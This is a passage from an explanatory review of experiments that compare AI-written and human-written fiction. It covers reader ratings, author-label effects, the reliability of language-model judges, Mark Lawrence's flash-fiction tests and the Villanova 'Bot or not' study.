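When readers were told truthfully who or what had written each synopsis, BART's overall lead shrank by more than half, and its advantage in making readers want to see the film disappeared. Readers who believed everything came from a machine rated creativity higher, including for the human synopses. Some said they were surprised by how good the texts were. They may have been judging the texts against what they expected of a computer rather than against other writers.

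But each row has a different group of only about twenty readers, so a group with more generous readers could look like an effect of the labels. The drop for labeled AI text fits the label effect that Haverals and Martin found with a much larger sample, though labels had no reliable effect in *Know Your Author*. The creativity scores for BART and for people are within 0.07 of each other in every row, so any effect of the labels on those scores was about the same for both.

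### Newer models on the same tasks

GPT-4, the strongest model in the pterodactyl experiment, had been out for a month when it wrote its stories in 2023, and developers have since replaced it many times.

No one appears to have published a full rerun of any of these three experiments with current models and new readers. The pterodactyl experiment would need a fresh prompt, as Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2024) point out in *The Unlikely Duel*, because the original prompt and all 65 stories are now online, where developers could collect them as training data. In their follow-up, *The Kate Chopin experiment* (Williams and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026), ten people and four models wrote a new story, but the study examines how they wrote it, through interviews with the people and an analysis of the models' process, and does not repeat the ratings. *The Reader is the Metric* reanalyzes the old ratings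 of the duels and the synopses.

Evidence from newer models conflicts on absorption. In three experiments, Chu and Liu's *Can AI tell good stories?* (2024) found that GPT-4's narratives often matched human ones on this measure. The human texts were persuasive stories that social scientists use in research and public campaigns. Even so, Chu thought that AI was still weaker than people at writing engaging stories, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Appel's team also cites a 2025 experiment by Raffloer and Green, in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. Genre, the newer model, or both may matter here.

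The synopsis task comes closest to a rerun. Marco and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same 60 titles, with a one-line request to invent a synopsis. A linguist marked certain features in all the machine synopses, but no readers rated them.

| Share of 60 synopses | BART-large | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cliché phrase | 83% | 100% | 27% |
| Internally consistent | 68% | 95% | 100% |
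| A surprising association | 15% | 3% | 2% |

GPT-4o's synopses are cleaner than BART's, but more than half of them contain the word "secret" or "secrets", which BART never used. Marco and colleagues infer a trade-off in which larger models write more coherently but surprise the reader less. Their data can't show that size is the cause, because BART had trained on thousands of synopses while the GPT models had a one-line prompt. The counts are also small. One linguist judged nine of BART's synopses surprising, two of GPT-3.5's and one of GPT-4o's.

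Some of BART's surprises may also be accidents. In its synopsis of *The Convent*, a girl discovers that her convent is really an institution for the criminally insane and falls in love with the strict nun in charge, which a reader could take for invention. In another synopsis, a man's father dies in a car accident and later remarries, which the linguist counted as an error.

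## Reddit stories scored by readers and by a language model

Most of the models in the experiments with set tasks dated from 2023. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared models from late 2025 with hobby writers, using stories about as long as those in the set-task experiments. People and a model judge scored every story blind. The people saw little difference between the two groups' stories, but the model judge scored the models' stories higher on all eleven qualities.

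### A random draw from a writing forum

The human stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises and other users reply with stories. The writers are unpaid and pick the premises they like, and readers upvote the stories they enjoy. The team drew 100 stories at random from a 2018 collection of the forum's posts. No chatbot could have written them, which avoids the risk that writers hired online today use one. The five models may have trained on these stories, though.

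The study drew its human stories at random, so they include careless ones as well as popular ones. Their scores therefore reflect a typical contributor, and the forum's best writers might have scored higher.

For the machine stories, the team drew a separate set of 100 premises and gave 20 each to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The team prompted each model to act as a creative writer and write 200 to 500 words. It also told the models to vary the length at random, because models given the same request repeatedly tend to write stories of nearly the same length. The team used each vendor's default settings and gave no sample texts.

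The Reddit writers had no such word limit. Stories in another collection from the same forum average 550 words, so the human stories were probably longer than the models'. The Reddit writers and the models also answered different premises. A person who picks a premise probably already has an idea for it, while the models could not choose theirs.

### What the readers thought

The 115 volunteers ranged from professors to people with no link to a university, and 91% were native speakers of Italian. They gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. Each volunteer saw one random story at a time, scored it from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, and could stop whenever they liked.

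Every story was available in English and Italian. The models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the Reddit ones. Volunteers who read a Reddit story in Italian therefore read a person's plot in a competing model's words. The translation may have tidied clumsy prose or flattened a distinctive voice, but the study can't show which.

| Quality | Readers: Reddit | Readers: AI | Model judge: Reddit | Model judge: AI |
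|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
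| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers gave the models higher average scores on ten of the eleven qualities, but only two of the gaps are statistically significant. These are elaboration, meaning richness of detail (3.54 to 3.17, *p* = 0.005), and authenticity (3.50 to 3.27, *p* = 0.025). The authenticity result is odd, because that quality was defined as whether the text had a personal voice or seemed mechanical, artificial or copied.

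The authenticity result is the weaker of the two. If the stories did not differ, eleven independent tests would still produce at least one false positive 43% of the time (1 − 0.95¹¹). These tests are not independent, because readers' scores for different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

The models' stories scored 0.11 points higher than the Reddit writers' in overall creativity. Given the standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.14 points in the Reddit writers' favor to 0.36 in the models'. The study rules out a large difference between these two groups of stories, at least for these readers.

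### Six perfect scores

The model judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. It scored each of the eleven qualities in a separate prompt, because early trials that asked for all eleven at once gave scores that were too similar. The team ran the whole process three times.

On six qualities, including originality and overall creativity, the judge gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5, so those scores can't separate GPT-5.2 from Mistral Large 3, or a good AI story from a dull one. The scale probably contributed, because the instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", and almost any competent story gives clear evidence of some detail or some imagination. Even the Reddit stories averaged 4.90 for creativity.

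The judge gave its lowest scores for usefulness, defined as how well a story answers the original request. Its instructions included the story but not the premise, so the judge had little basis for this score. The instructions also called for a 3 when the text was too ambiguous to judge, which may explain many of the lower scores.

### Do the judge and the readers rank the same stories highly?

A judge that scores too generously could still put stories in the right order. To check, Tutone and colleagues compared the two sets of scores for the Reddit stories using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. If there are no ties, tau is

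τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of stories that the readers and the judge put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The team used a version that adjusts for ties, which were common because so many of the judge's scores were 5.

The highest tau was 0.31, for elaboration. Without ties, that would mean the judge and the readers put about two in three pairs of stories in the same order, compared with one in two by chance. For overall creativity tau was 0.23. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's scores were almost unrelated to the readers'. The values for effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

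Part of the weak agreement comes from the readers. With only about two ratings per story, the readers' average is a rough measure of what people in general would think. If any two readers' scores for the same stories correlate at 0.3, the average of two readers correlates at about 0.68 with the opinion of a very large crowd, which is about 0.48 on Kendall's scale. Even a perfect judge could not be expected to score higher than that, so 0.31 may be a better result than it looks. The small number of ratings does not explain a tau of 0.01, however.

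The judge's creativity scores were also associated with different qualities than the readers' scores. Readers' scores correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and showed no correlation with surprise.

The team then looked at perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. A perplexity of 20 means the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. The judge tended to give lower scores on every quality to stories with higher perplexity, and the link was strongest for originality and novelty. Readers also slightly favored more predictable stories, though the correlation was never stronger than −0.23.

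Other automatic measures did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text already appears word for word in a large collection of web pages, correlated at only 0.07 with readers' creativity scores.

### Why a model judge can't stand in for readers

The language model judge gave all 100 AI stories the top creativity score of 5, so the 100 Reddit stories could at best tie with them. Readers rated the two groups about equally creative. On surprise, readers scored the Reddit stories 0.13 points higher, but the judge favored the AI stories by the same margin.

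Model judges are better at ranking whole story-writing systems than at scoring single stories. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), which used 1,056 stories, found high correlations with human ratings at the system level, although the models struggled to justify their scores. Liu and colleagues' survey reports the same pattern, with moderate to weak correlations for single stories. Averaging over many stories cancels random mistakes, so a judge can be unreliable on each story and still rank systems well. But averaging does not remove a bias that raises or lowers the scores of all the stories from one side, and this bias matters most when comparing people with models.

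The model judges in the cue-word study also favored the AI stories. Llama wrote none of the stories it judged, although Tutone and colleagues call the effect self-preference. Research outside fiction suggests that models share a general preference for model-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

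*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the data from 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The extra preference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. One of 5 points would very probably have shown up in the data. Using a judge model that did not enter the contest is therefore not enough to make it fair.

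A model judge may favor machine prose when texts are unlabeled, but strongly favor whatever text is labeled "human." When Haverals and Martin gave their labeled passages to 13 models, the label "human" shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, about two and a half times as much as it shifted people's.

Nobody has settled where the preference for machine prose comes from. One possible cause is the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, since it makes the model's own writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models through that training. The models' stories became more predictable, but when the models were asked which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly increased. After training, when asked which was "more creative", every model failed a basic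 check that compared a story with the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B is ten times the size of these models, so it may not share this fault.

### LitBench and the taste of Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used stories from the same forum and found more favorable results for model judges. Its test has 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair answering the same premise, and counts a judge as right when it chooses the story with more upvotes.

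To make upvotes a more reliable measure of readers' preferences, the team used only stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvote counts differed by at least 25%. The winner was always the more recent post, so more time online can't explain its lead. Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the original pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

| Judge | Chose the story with more upvotes |
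|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ready-made | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 and 78% to about 0.56. The trained judge learned from 43,827 other pairs to give the story with more upvotes a higher score. The predicted chance that story A beats story B is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores, so a story that scores 2 has a 73% chance of beating one that scores 1. The team also trained judges that only name the better story, and the best of these did almost as well. Making that kind of judge write out its reasons first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

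Newer judge models have not closed the gap. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six open models built to judge all kinds of text. The models scored between 57% and 70% on LitBench.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results on human-written stories are more similar than they appear. Without ties, a tau of 0.23 for creativity would mean that Llama-3.3-70B and the readers ordered about 61% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.31 for elaboration would mean about 65%. The small open models had similar scores on LitBench.

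LitBench was also an easier test. It left out close calls, and its human verdicts came from the votes of many readers instead of two. The judges chose between two stories, which avoids the problem of a scale where nearly everything gets a 5. The team also tried several prompts for the judges, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes, and kept the one that worked best.

The bigger difference is that LitBench compares forum stories only with each other. A judge could score 100% on it and still rank every AI story above every human one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% therefore doesn't show whether it would judge fairly between stories by people and stories by language models.

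Even the trained judge was much weaker on machine-written stories. Fein's team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories from 40 premises, and the trained judge picked the best and the worst for each. Online readers preferred its best pick to its worst only 56.4% of the time, according to the published version (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories, according to the 2025 version. The trained judge was also close to chance on four of five other tests of writing quality, most of which used AI text.

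The trained judge may have learned what Reddit users like rather than what makes a good story. When the team read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke. Upvotes also reflect timing and the writer's reputation, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. The judge's scores would be a poor guide for a reader who wanted a quiet, sad story.

*StoryAlign* (2026) included both human-written and model-written stories in its test of judges. Existing judge models matched people's preferences poorly and often chose the model-written story over the human one. The paper's own judge, trained on human-written stories and real readers' preferences, did better.

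## Flash fiction by four fantasy novelists and ChatGPT

Most of the writers in the experiments described so far were students, recruits from research websites or hobbyists. Mark Lawrence, the fantasy novelist who wrote *Prince of Thorns*, compared ChatGPT with professional authors in two public tests on his blog, in September 2023 and August 2025. Both used flash fiction, which is complete stories of a few hundred words, and these stories were about 350 words long. The authors did better overall in 2023, but in 2025 ChatGPT wrote the top-rated story and its stories had the higher average rating.

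### Dragons in 2023

Lawrence described the first test in *So ... is AI writing any good?* (2023). The novelists and ChatGPT 4, then the paid version, each wrote a piece of fiction based on "meeting a dragon". ChatGPT also got a short hint about tone or setting, for variety. Readers voted in two polls per story, one on how much they enjoyed it and one on whether a person or a machine had written it.

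*AI writing results* (Lawrence, 2023) compares eight stories, four by ChatGPT and four by authors whose books had sold in the thousands. The page also includes two more human stories, but the comparison excludes them because they came in late and did not quite match the stated conditions.

When every poll had at least 100 votes, readers had a statistically clear verdict on the origin of only four of the eight stories, and three of those verdicts were right. Once the polls had 374 to 911 votes each, readers had a clear verdict on seven, and five were right. The extra votes came in after Lawrence had published the answers, so the earlier count is cleaner. Readers could also see the enjoyment scores while they voted, and he suspected that a run of one-star ratings may have led some people to guess that a machine wrote the story.

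A human story had the highest rating, and ChatGPT stories came second and third. Most voters thought a person had written the second-place story, though it opens with "In the heart of the bustling city", a stock phrase that Ismayilzada's team often found in models' five-sentence stories. Another ChatGPT story did badly after Lawrence asked for nineteenth-century language. It begins beneath "the tumultuous waves of the tempestuous sea". Each side had only four stories, so one unlucky instruction can lower the model's average.

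### Demons in 2025

For the second test, Lawrence recruited three much better-known writers, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron. Together the four had sold around 15 million books. *So ... is AI writing any good? .... PART 2!* (2025) describes the task as writing a piece of fiction based on "a demon". The four novelists wrote fairly quickly, though not carelessly. ChatGPT 5, then newly released, wrote the other four stories.

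| Order on the page | Writer | Story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Janny Wurts | Islanders cross a new bridge to the mainland and turn into demons |
| 2 | Christian Cameron | An archangel questions a foul-mouthed demon in its cell |
| 3 | ChatGPT 5 | A priest and a demon kill each other in a chapel |
| 4 | ChatGPT 5 | A miller's apprentice frees a chained demon, which turns on him |
| 5 | ChatGPT 5 | A demon in a shabby suit asks a tired city dweller to speak a name |
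| 6 | Mark Lawrence | A demon explains possession as a dispute between landlord and tenant |
| 7 | ChatGPT 5 | A polite demon takes tea and borrows *Pride and Prejudice* |
| 8 | Robin Hobb | A father scolds his daughter after a sleepover, and a demon laughs in the basement |

ChatGPT again got brief hints about tone or setting. For some stories Lawrence also asked for swearing and em-dashes, so that readers couldn't rely on those as clues. In his posts he gives only the prompt for story 5, which he recalled from memory. It asked for a 350-word fantasy in a modern setting, in "a more literary style". He does not say there whether he kept the first story ChatGPT produced each time.

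Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, counted about 3,000 votes on the origin of story 1, falling fairly smoothly to 1,129 on the rating of story 8. News reports give smaller numbers because they used an earlier version of his post, which is quoted in a fan-forum thread, *Algorithms and automation* (2025), and gives 964 votes at the start and 474 at the end. So about two-thirds of the votes on story 1 arrived after the answers were public. These later votes do not seem to have changed the verdicts, since PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, which used the earlier count, gives the same tally as the final version.

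As a group, readers correctly judged whether a person or ChatGPT wrote three of the stories, misjudged three, and were too evenly split to call on the other two. A sizable majority thought a person wrote Lawrence's story and a machine wrote Wurts's. The most popular story was number 5, about the demon in the suit. Lawrence didn't say which author got which score, because it seemed unfair to invite colleagues and then embarrass them, but he revealed that a human story came second. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, from a blog that promotes AI-assisted fiction, ChatGPT wrote three of the top four stories.

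One of the four authors also took the test, got four of five guesses wrong and chose two of ChatGPT's stories as favorites. ChatGPT, in a new session, was also poor at identifying its own stories.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT 4 | ChatGPT 5 |
| Authors' book sales | Thousands | About 15 million between them |
| Votes per poll | 374 to 911 | About 3,000, falling to 1,129 |
| Clear verdicts on origin | 7 of 8, with 5 right | 6 of 8, with 3 right |
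| Top-rated story | Human | ChatGPT |
| Better on the whole | Authors | ChatGPT |

The reversal may be due to two years of progress in the model, but the authors, the prompt and the voters changed too. With four stories on each side, the result could also have reversed by chance.

### What guessing alone would produce

Many readers reported getting six of the eight origins right in 2025 and felt rather pleased. There are two possible answers for each story, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in all eight. One of them is entirely right, eight have a single mistake and 28 have two mistakes, since there are 28 ways to choose which two stories to get wrong. Someone who tosses a coin for each story therefore gets six or more right with probability

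(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 37 / 256 ≈ 14%

Lawrence made the same point with a rounded figure of 15%. A reader who assumes that there are four stories of each kind has better odds. Lawrence had not told voters about this split, but some guessed it. There are 70 ways to mark four of the eight stories as ChatGPT's. One gets all eight right, and 16 swap one story of each kind and get six right, so guessing gives six or more right 17 times in 70, or 24%.

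His wider conclusion, that the public does no better than a coin toss, needs more care because it rests on majority votes, and a majority can be tiny. With 3,000 votes, a split of 52 to 48 is statistically significant, so a "wrong" verdict may mean only that slightly more than half of the voters erred. There were also only six verdicts. If the majority were right about 70% of such stories in the long run, it would still get three or fewer out of six right about a quarter of the time. The 2023 result of five out of seven could also be luck, because a coin toss would do at least that well 23% of the time. The two tests therefore don't show that readers got worse at spotting machine-written stories.

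Four stories per side are also too few to conclude much from the ratings. If authorship made no difference, one side or the other would take at least three of the top four places in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about half the time. More votes on the same eight stories would not change that.

### Novelists at 350 words

The most common complaint about the test, first raised by Lawrence, is that the human writers were working outside their usual length. Novelists practice long fiction much more than short fiction, and the only writer who declined the invitation did so because "Short fiction really isn't my forte."

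His defense was that AI does best at flash fiction, so that is where to look for the point where readers can no longer tell AI writing from human writing. We would learn very little from a contest that people were sure to win. This is a good reason to test short stories, but not to have novelists write them. Regular flash fiction writers would have been a harder test for ChatGPT at the same length, and several commenters asked for such a test.

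A novelist can spend chapters making a reader care about a character, but a 350-word story has room for perhaps one idea, and deciding what to leave out is a different skill. Fame as a novelist is therefore weak evidence of a strong human comparison group in flash fiction, and hobbyists like those on r/WritingPrompts may well have had more practice at it than Hobb or Wurts.

The blog post Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* goes further and calls most of the eight stories, human and machine, atrocious. It calls only Lawrence's competently written, and ranks Hobb's story and ChatGPT's story about a tea-drinking demon next. In the opening of the winning story, the demon licks condensation off a bus stop "as if tasting the air for secrets", and the critic's friends could not agree on what this describes. The critic also finds that the plums,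 brake lights and headphones that follow don't add up to anything. Another objection is that ChatGPT's chapel fight ends on the slogan "Don't pray. Fight.", although the priest never showed any reluctance to fight.

The critic thinks the human stories are little better. He or she objects to Wurts's ten-year-old who "smirked with a swagger", and finds the grotesque demon in Cameron's story a strained attempt to shock. In the critic's view, ChatGPT won because the professionals' flash fiction was bad and the voters were not reading closely.

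This is one critic's reading, made after the answers were revealed, so it was not blind. Some of the complaints would also apply to plenty of fiction that readers love. Still, the argument limits the ratings to showing that voters liked ChatGPT's stories more than four that busy novelists wrote quickly in an unfamiliar form, not that ChatGPT's stories are better than good flash fiction.

### Who voted, and in what order

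The voters were self-selected. Most followed a fantasy novelist's blog or saw the test shared online, and in 2023 many were writers. Some probably knew Lawrence's style. A poster in *Algorithms and automation* suggested this as a reason why so many identified his story as human, but added that it may simply have been better than the other authors' stories.

Many voters also gave up partway. A commenter on Thing of Things described losing interest after two mediocre stories, and anyone who did that while the polls were open would not have rated the later ones. If impatient readers give lower ratings, their absence would raise the later stories' averages.

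This matters less for the totals than it might seem, because the two groups of stories had similar average positions. The ChatGPT stories appeared third, fourth, fifth and seventh, an average position of 4.75, and the human ones first, second, sixth and eighth, an average of 4.25. If ratings rose by 0.05 stars with each story as the harsh readers left, ChatGPT's average would gain only 0.025 stars relative to the human average. A steady drift of this kind could reverse the result only if the two averages were almost equal.

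The fixed order could still hurt a particular story. Hobb's is about a father dealing with what looks like ordinary teenage mischief until the last lines bring in holy water and silver knives. As Thing of Things pointed out, the surprise fails for a reader who has just finished seven stories about demons and expects an eighth. Showing the stories in a random order would have spread this disadvantage evenly. Lawrence said that his test was not a proper scientific study and that he was wary of taking too much of volunteers' time.

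### Readers who spotted all four

Four commenters on Lawrence's two posts reported scoring eight out of eight, and all four said they had worked with AI a good deal or followed it closely. AI Central reports that two authors who regularly use AI scored seven.

Luck could explain some of the perfect scores. If 1,129 people guessed at random on every story, about four would get them all right, and they would be more likely to mention it than people who got three right. But luck does not explain why all four perfect scorers knew AI well, and heavy chatbot users were also better at spotting AI writing in the study by Appel and colleagues. Skill is the likelier explanation for at least some of the four scores. Giving the same people new stories would test this.

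One commenter who did more or less that had scored ten out of ten in 2023 but got two out of eight in 2025.

People named clues including similes that don't make sense on inspection and heavy use of em-dashes, which Lawrence had partly planted. One commenter noticed that every ChatGPT story has the word "demon" in its first sentence, while only one of the human stories, Wurts's, mentions demons there. Using that rule to tell them apart sorts seven of the eight stories correctly. But clues found after seeing the answers usually look more reliable than they are, and the same rule with the word "dragon" sorts only five of the eight main stories of 2023 correctly.

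### Lawrence's prediction about longer stories

Lawrence was confident that human authors would easily beat ChatGPT at longer stories. He expected a "100% result in favour of the humans" if authors wrote eight novellas of 20,000 words and enough readers finished them, but he thought he could persuade neither group and did not try. He based his view on an AI-written book he had recently read, which he found tolerable page by page but awful as a whole because the text repeated itself and strayed from the plot.

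He was writing about the models of August 2025. No experiment since then has used novellas like his or readers like his, and those with *New Yorker* stories stop at several thousand words. AI Central expected the opposite result and said that the publisher Castalia House was planning a novel-length test.

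## Six stories, 1,682 readers, and true and false author labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a more controlled test than Lawrence, whose voters read up to eight stories in a fixed order and had to guess who wrote them. Their study, *Bot or not*, appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. They used six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on matching themes, and told each reader who had written the story, often falsely. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than the human ones, but they also gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the story.

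### One story per reader

The readers were adults recruited through Prolific, who rated a story for quality and for how absorbing it was. The researchers' preprint abstract describes people who read either a human-written or an AI-generated story, so each person read one of the six. That gives about 280 readers per story, or 140 per story under each label. Press accounts disagree about how much each person read, and Il Foglio reported that all 1,682 participants read six stories.

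The preprint also lists fewer readers for this experiment, 1,498 compared with 1,682 in the published version. Researchers often recruit more people or change the rules for discarding careless answers while a paper is under review, and either could explain the increase. The main findings are the same in both versions.

Giving each reader a single story avoids two problems in Lawrence's test, where readers could tire of demons before the last story or give up partway through the series. But readers had nothing to compare their story with, so one person's 5 might be another's 4. Random assignment evens this out on average, because generous and harsh readers are about equally likely to get each story.

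### The text mattered more than the label

According to Il Foglio, ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for absorption, and scores rose another 3% when readers believed a person had written the story. The table uses these percentages to give rough quality ratings, with a human story labeled as ChatGPT's set at 100. It assumes that the label had the same effect on both kinds of story.

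| | Reader told "ChatGPT" | Reader told "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Story by a person | 100 | 103 |
| Story by ChatGPT | 106 | 109 |

The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that readers thought a person had written, as the table implies. The table also implies that ChatGPT would keep a small lead, 106 to 103, if every label were true. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* suggested that perception may be a bigger obstacle for AI fiction than quality. Perception looks like a fairly small obstacle here, since a human label raised ratings only about half as much as ChatGPT's text did.

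Labels had a larger effect in Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, where true labels reduced GPT-4's share of readers' choices from a majority to a minority. Their readers chose between two labeled passages, so a slight leaning toward the one labeled human could decide a close choice. In the Villanova study, where each reader rated one labeled story, the same leaning could only change the rating slightly.

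A lead of 6% is also modest. If the human stories averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, ChatGPT's would average 5.3. In the German experiment by Appel's team, absorption ratings varied between readers with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much variation, a randomly chosen reader of a ChatGPT story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a human story about 57% of the time.

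Weisberg has suggested that readers liked ChatGPT's stories because they were clearer, more direct and easier to process. Readers of the human stories had to work out the theme from what the characters said and did, while ChatGPT usually stated it outright. The result could therefore depend on how much effort readers are willing to make. Someone paid through a recruitment site to read one story may value clarity more than a subscriber to a literary magazine.

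ChatGPT may also have based its plots on the human stories. According to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, the model generated its three stories from the three human ones. Other accounts mention only similar themes. If the newspaper is right, ChatGPT started with a situation, characters and an ending that a person had already worked out. Its higher ratings would then show that it can retell a story in a way readers like, which is easier than inventing one. The preprint's abstract doesn't give the version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how recent the model was.

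### What three pairs can show

With so many readers, chance differences between them are unlikely to explain ChatGPT's lead on these six stories. Matching the themes also prevents one side from winning because it had more appealing subjects. But three pairs of stories are too few to show much about how ChatGPT compares with human writers in general.

The two questions need different calculations. For the question about these six stories, suppose that ChatGPT's average lead was 0.3 points, that 841 people read stories of each kind, and that readers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the lead would be 1.2 × √(2/841) ≈ 0.06, about a fifth of the lead itself. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a million experiments.

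To ask about other stories, the researcher has to treat the three pairs as a sample and look at how much the lead varies from pair to pair. An invented example shows how much depends on that variation:

| ChatGPT's lead in each of three pairs | Average lead | *p*, with the pairs as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

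In the bottom row, nearly all of ChatGPT's lead comes from one pair, so one weak human story or one unusually good ChatGPT story would be enough to produce it. Even if ChatGPT won all three pairs, that would happen one time in eight if each pair were decided by a coin flip.

The finding about labels is more reliable because every story appeared with both labels, so the choice of stories could not produce a label effect. The label might still matter more for some kinds of story than for others.

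### Guessing the author

In two further experiments, 905 adults recruited through Prolific read stories by people and by language models and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. The *Bot or not* abstract reports that they did no better than chance. Il Foglio gives success rates of 39% and 52%.

The lower figure, 39%, is worse than chance. If it comes from about half of the 905 people, its standard error is around 2.4 percentage points, which puts it more than four standard errors below 50%, too far for guessing to explain. These readers probably noticed a difference between the stories and drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the readers of machine-written poems seem to have done.

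A few stories can also lower readers' overall success rate. If most readers mistake one ChatGPT story for a person's work, hundreds of people make the same error, and the total reflects that story more than readers' ability. Lawrence's second test had the same weakness, because most readers guessed wrong on some of its eight stories.

People who rated their own expertise with AI more highly were better at guessing authorship, but self-rated expertise in fiction made no such difference. Appel's team and Lawrence's commenters also provided evidence that familiarity with chatbots helps, so this is one of the more consistent findings about spotting machine-written stories. Reading many novels teaches people what good fiction is like, but not ChatGPT's habits, such as stating the theme outright. Someone who has seen the chatbot write fifty stories would recognize those habits even in a story they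 enjoyed.

Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn after being accused of using AI. The Villanova results suggest that an ordinary reader's guess about whether AI wrote a short story is poor evidence for such an accusation, and that a literary background alone doesn't make the guess much better.

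### Other experiments with author labels

Many other experimenters have found that people think less of a text when they believe AI wrote it. The largest study is by Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and colleagues. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes its sixteen experiments, which had 27,491 participants. In the first five, people rated the quality and creativity of poems and short stories written by ChatGPT, and how much they enjoyed them. The researchers varied the content to see whether this changed how people reacted to the label. They tried to reduce the bias but had little success, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The bias also applied to writing that AI had only helped with.

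AI labels also lower ratings of human writing. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) ran two experiments in which everyone read the same human-written stories, but some readers believed an AI had created them. The belief made the stories less absorbing, though the effect was smaller for science fiction. Readers may find a machine author less out of place in a story about machines or the future. A label effect measured on literary realism might therefore be larger than the effect on other genres.

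Chu and Liu's 2024 experiments varied both the author and the label, as the Villanova study did. They prompted ChatGPT to write three narratives from descriptions in published studies, and had more than 2,000 people read either these or the human originals. Some readers saw the true author's name and others the wrong one. One narrative was about 1,100 words long and two stories about health were about 480 words each, according to Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated*.

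These stories were meant to change minds, so Chu and Liu measured both absorption and counterarguing, which is how much a reader finds fault with a story while reading it. Absorbed readers tend to counterargue less, so if ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing, their readers should have counterargued more.

Chu and Liu wrote in Down To Earth that the human stories were generally more absorbing, whichever label they carried. But readers raised no more objections to the AI stories, and in several cases raised fewer. The AI stories were also about as persuasive overall as the human ones, according to the University of Florida. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's text was consistent and logical, which gives skeptical readers less to object to even in a less absorbing story.

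The label had a clearer effect. Readers found stories labeled as AI-written less appealing and were more skeptical of them, whoever had written them. A health campaign that told readers a chatbot wrote its story could make the story less persuasive, even if the text was as good as a human one.

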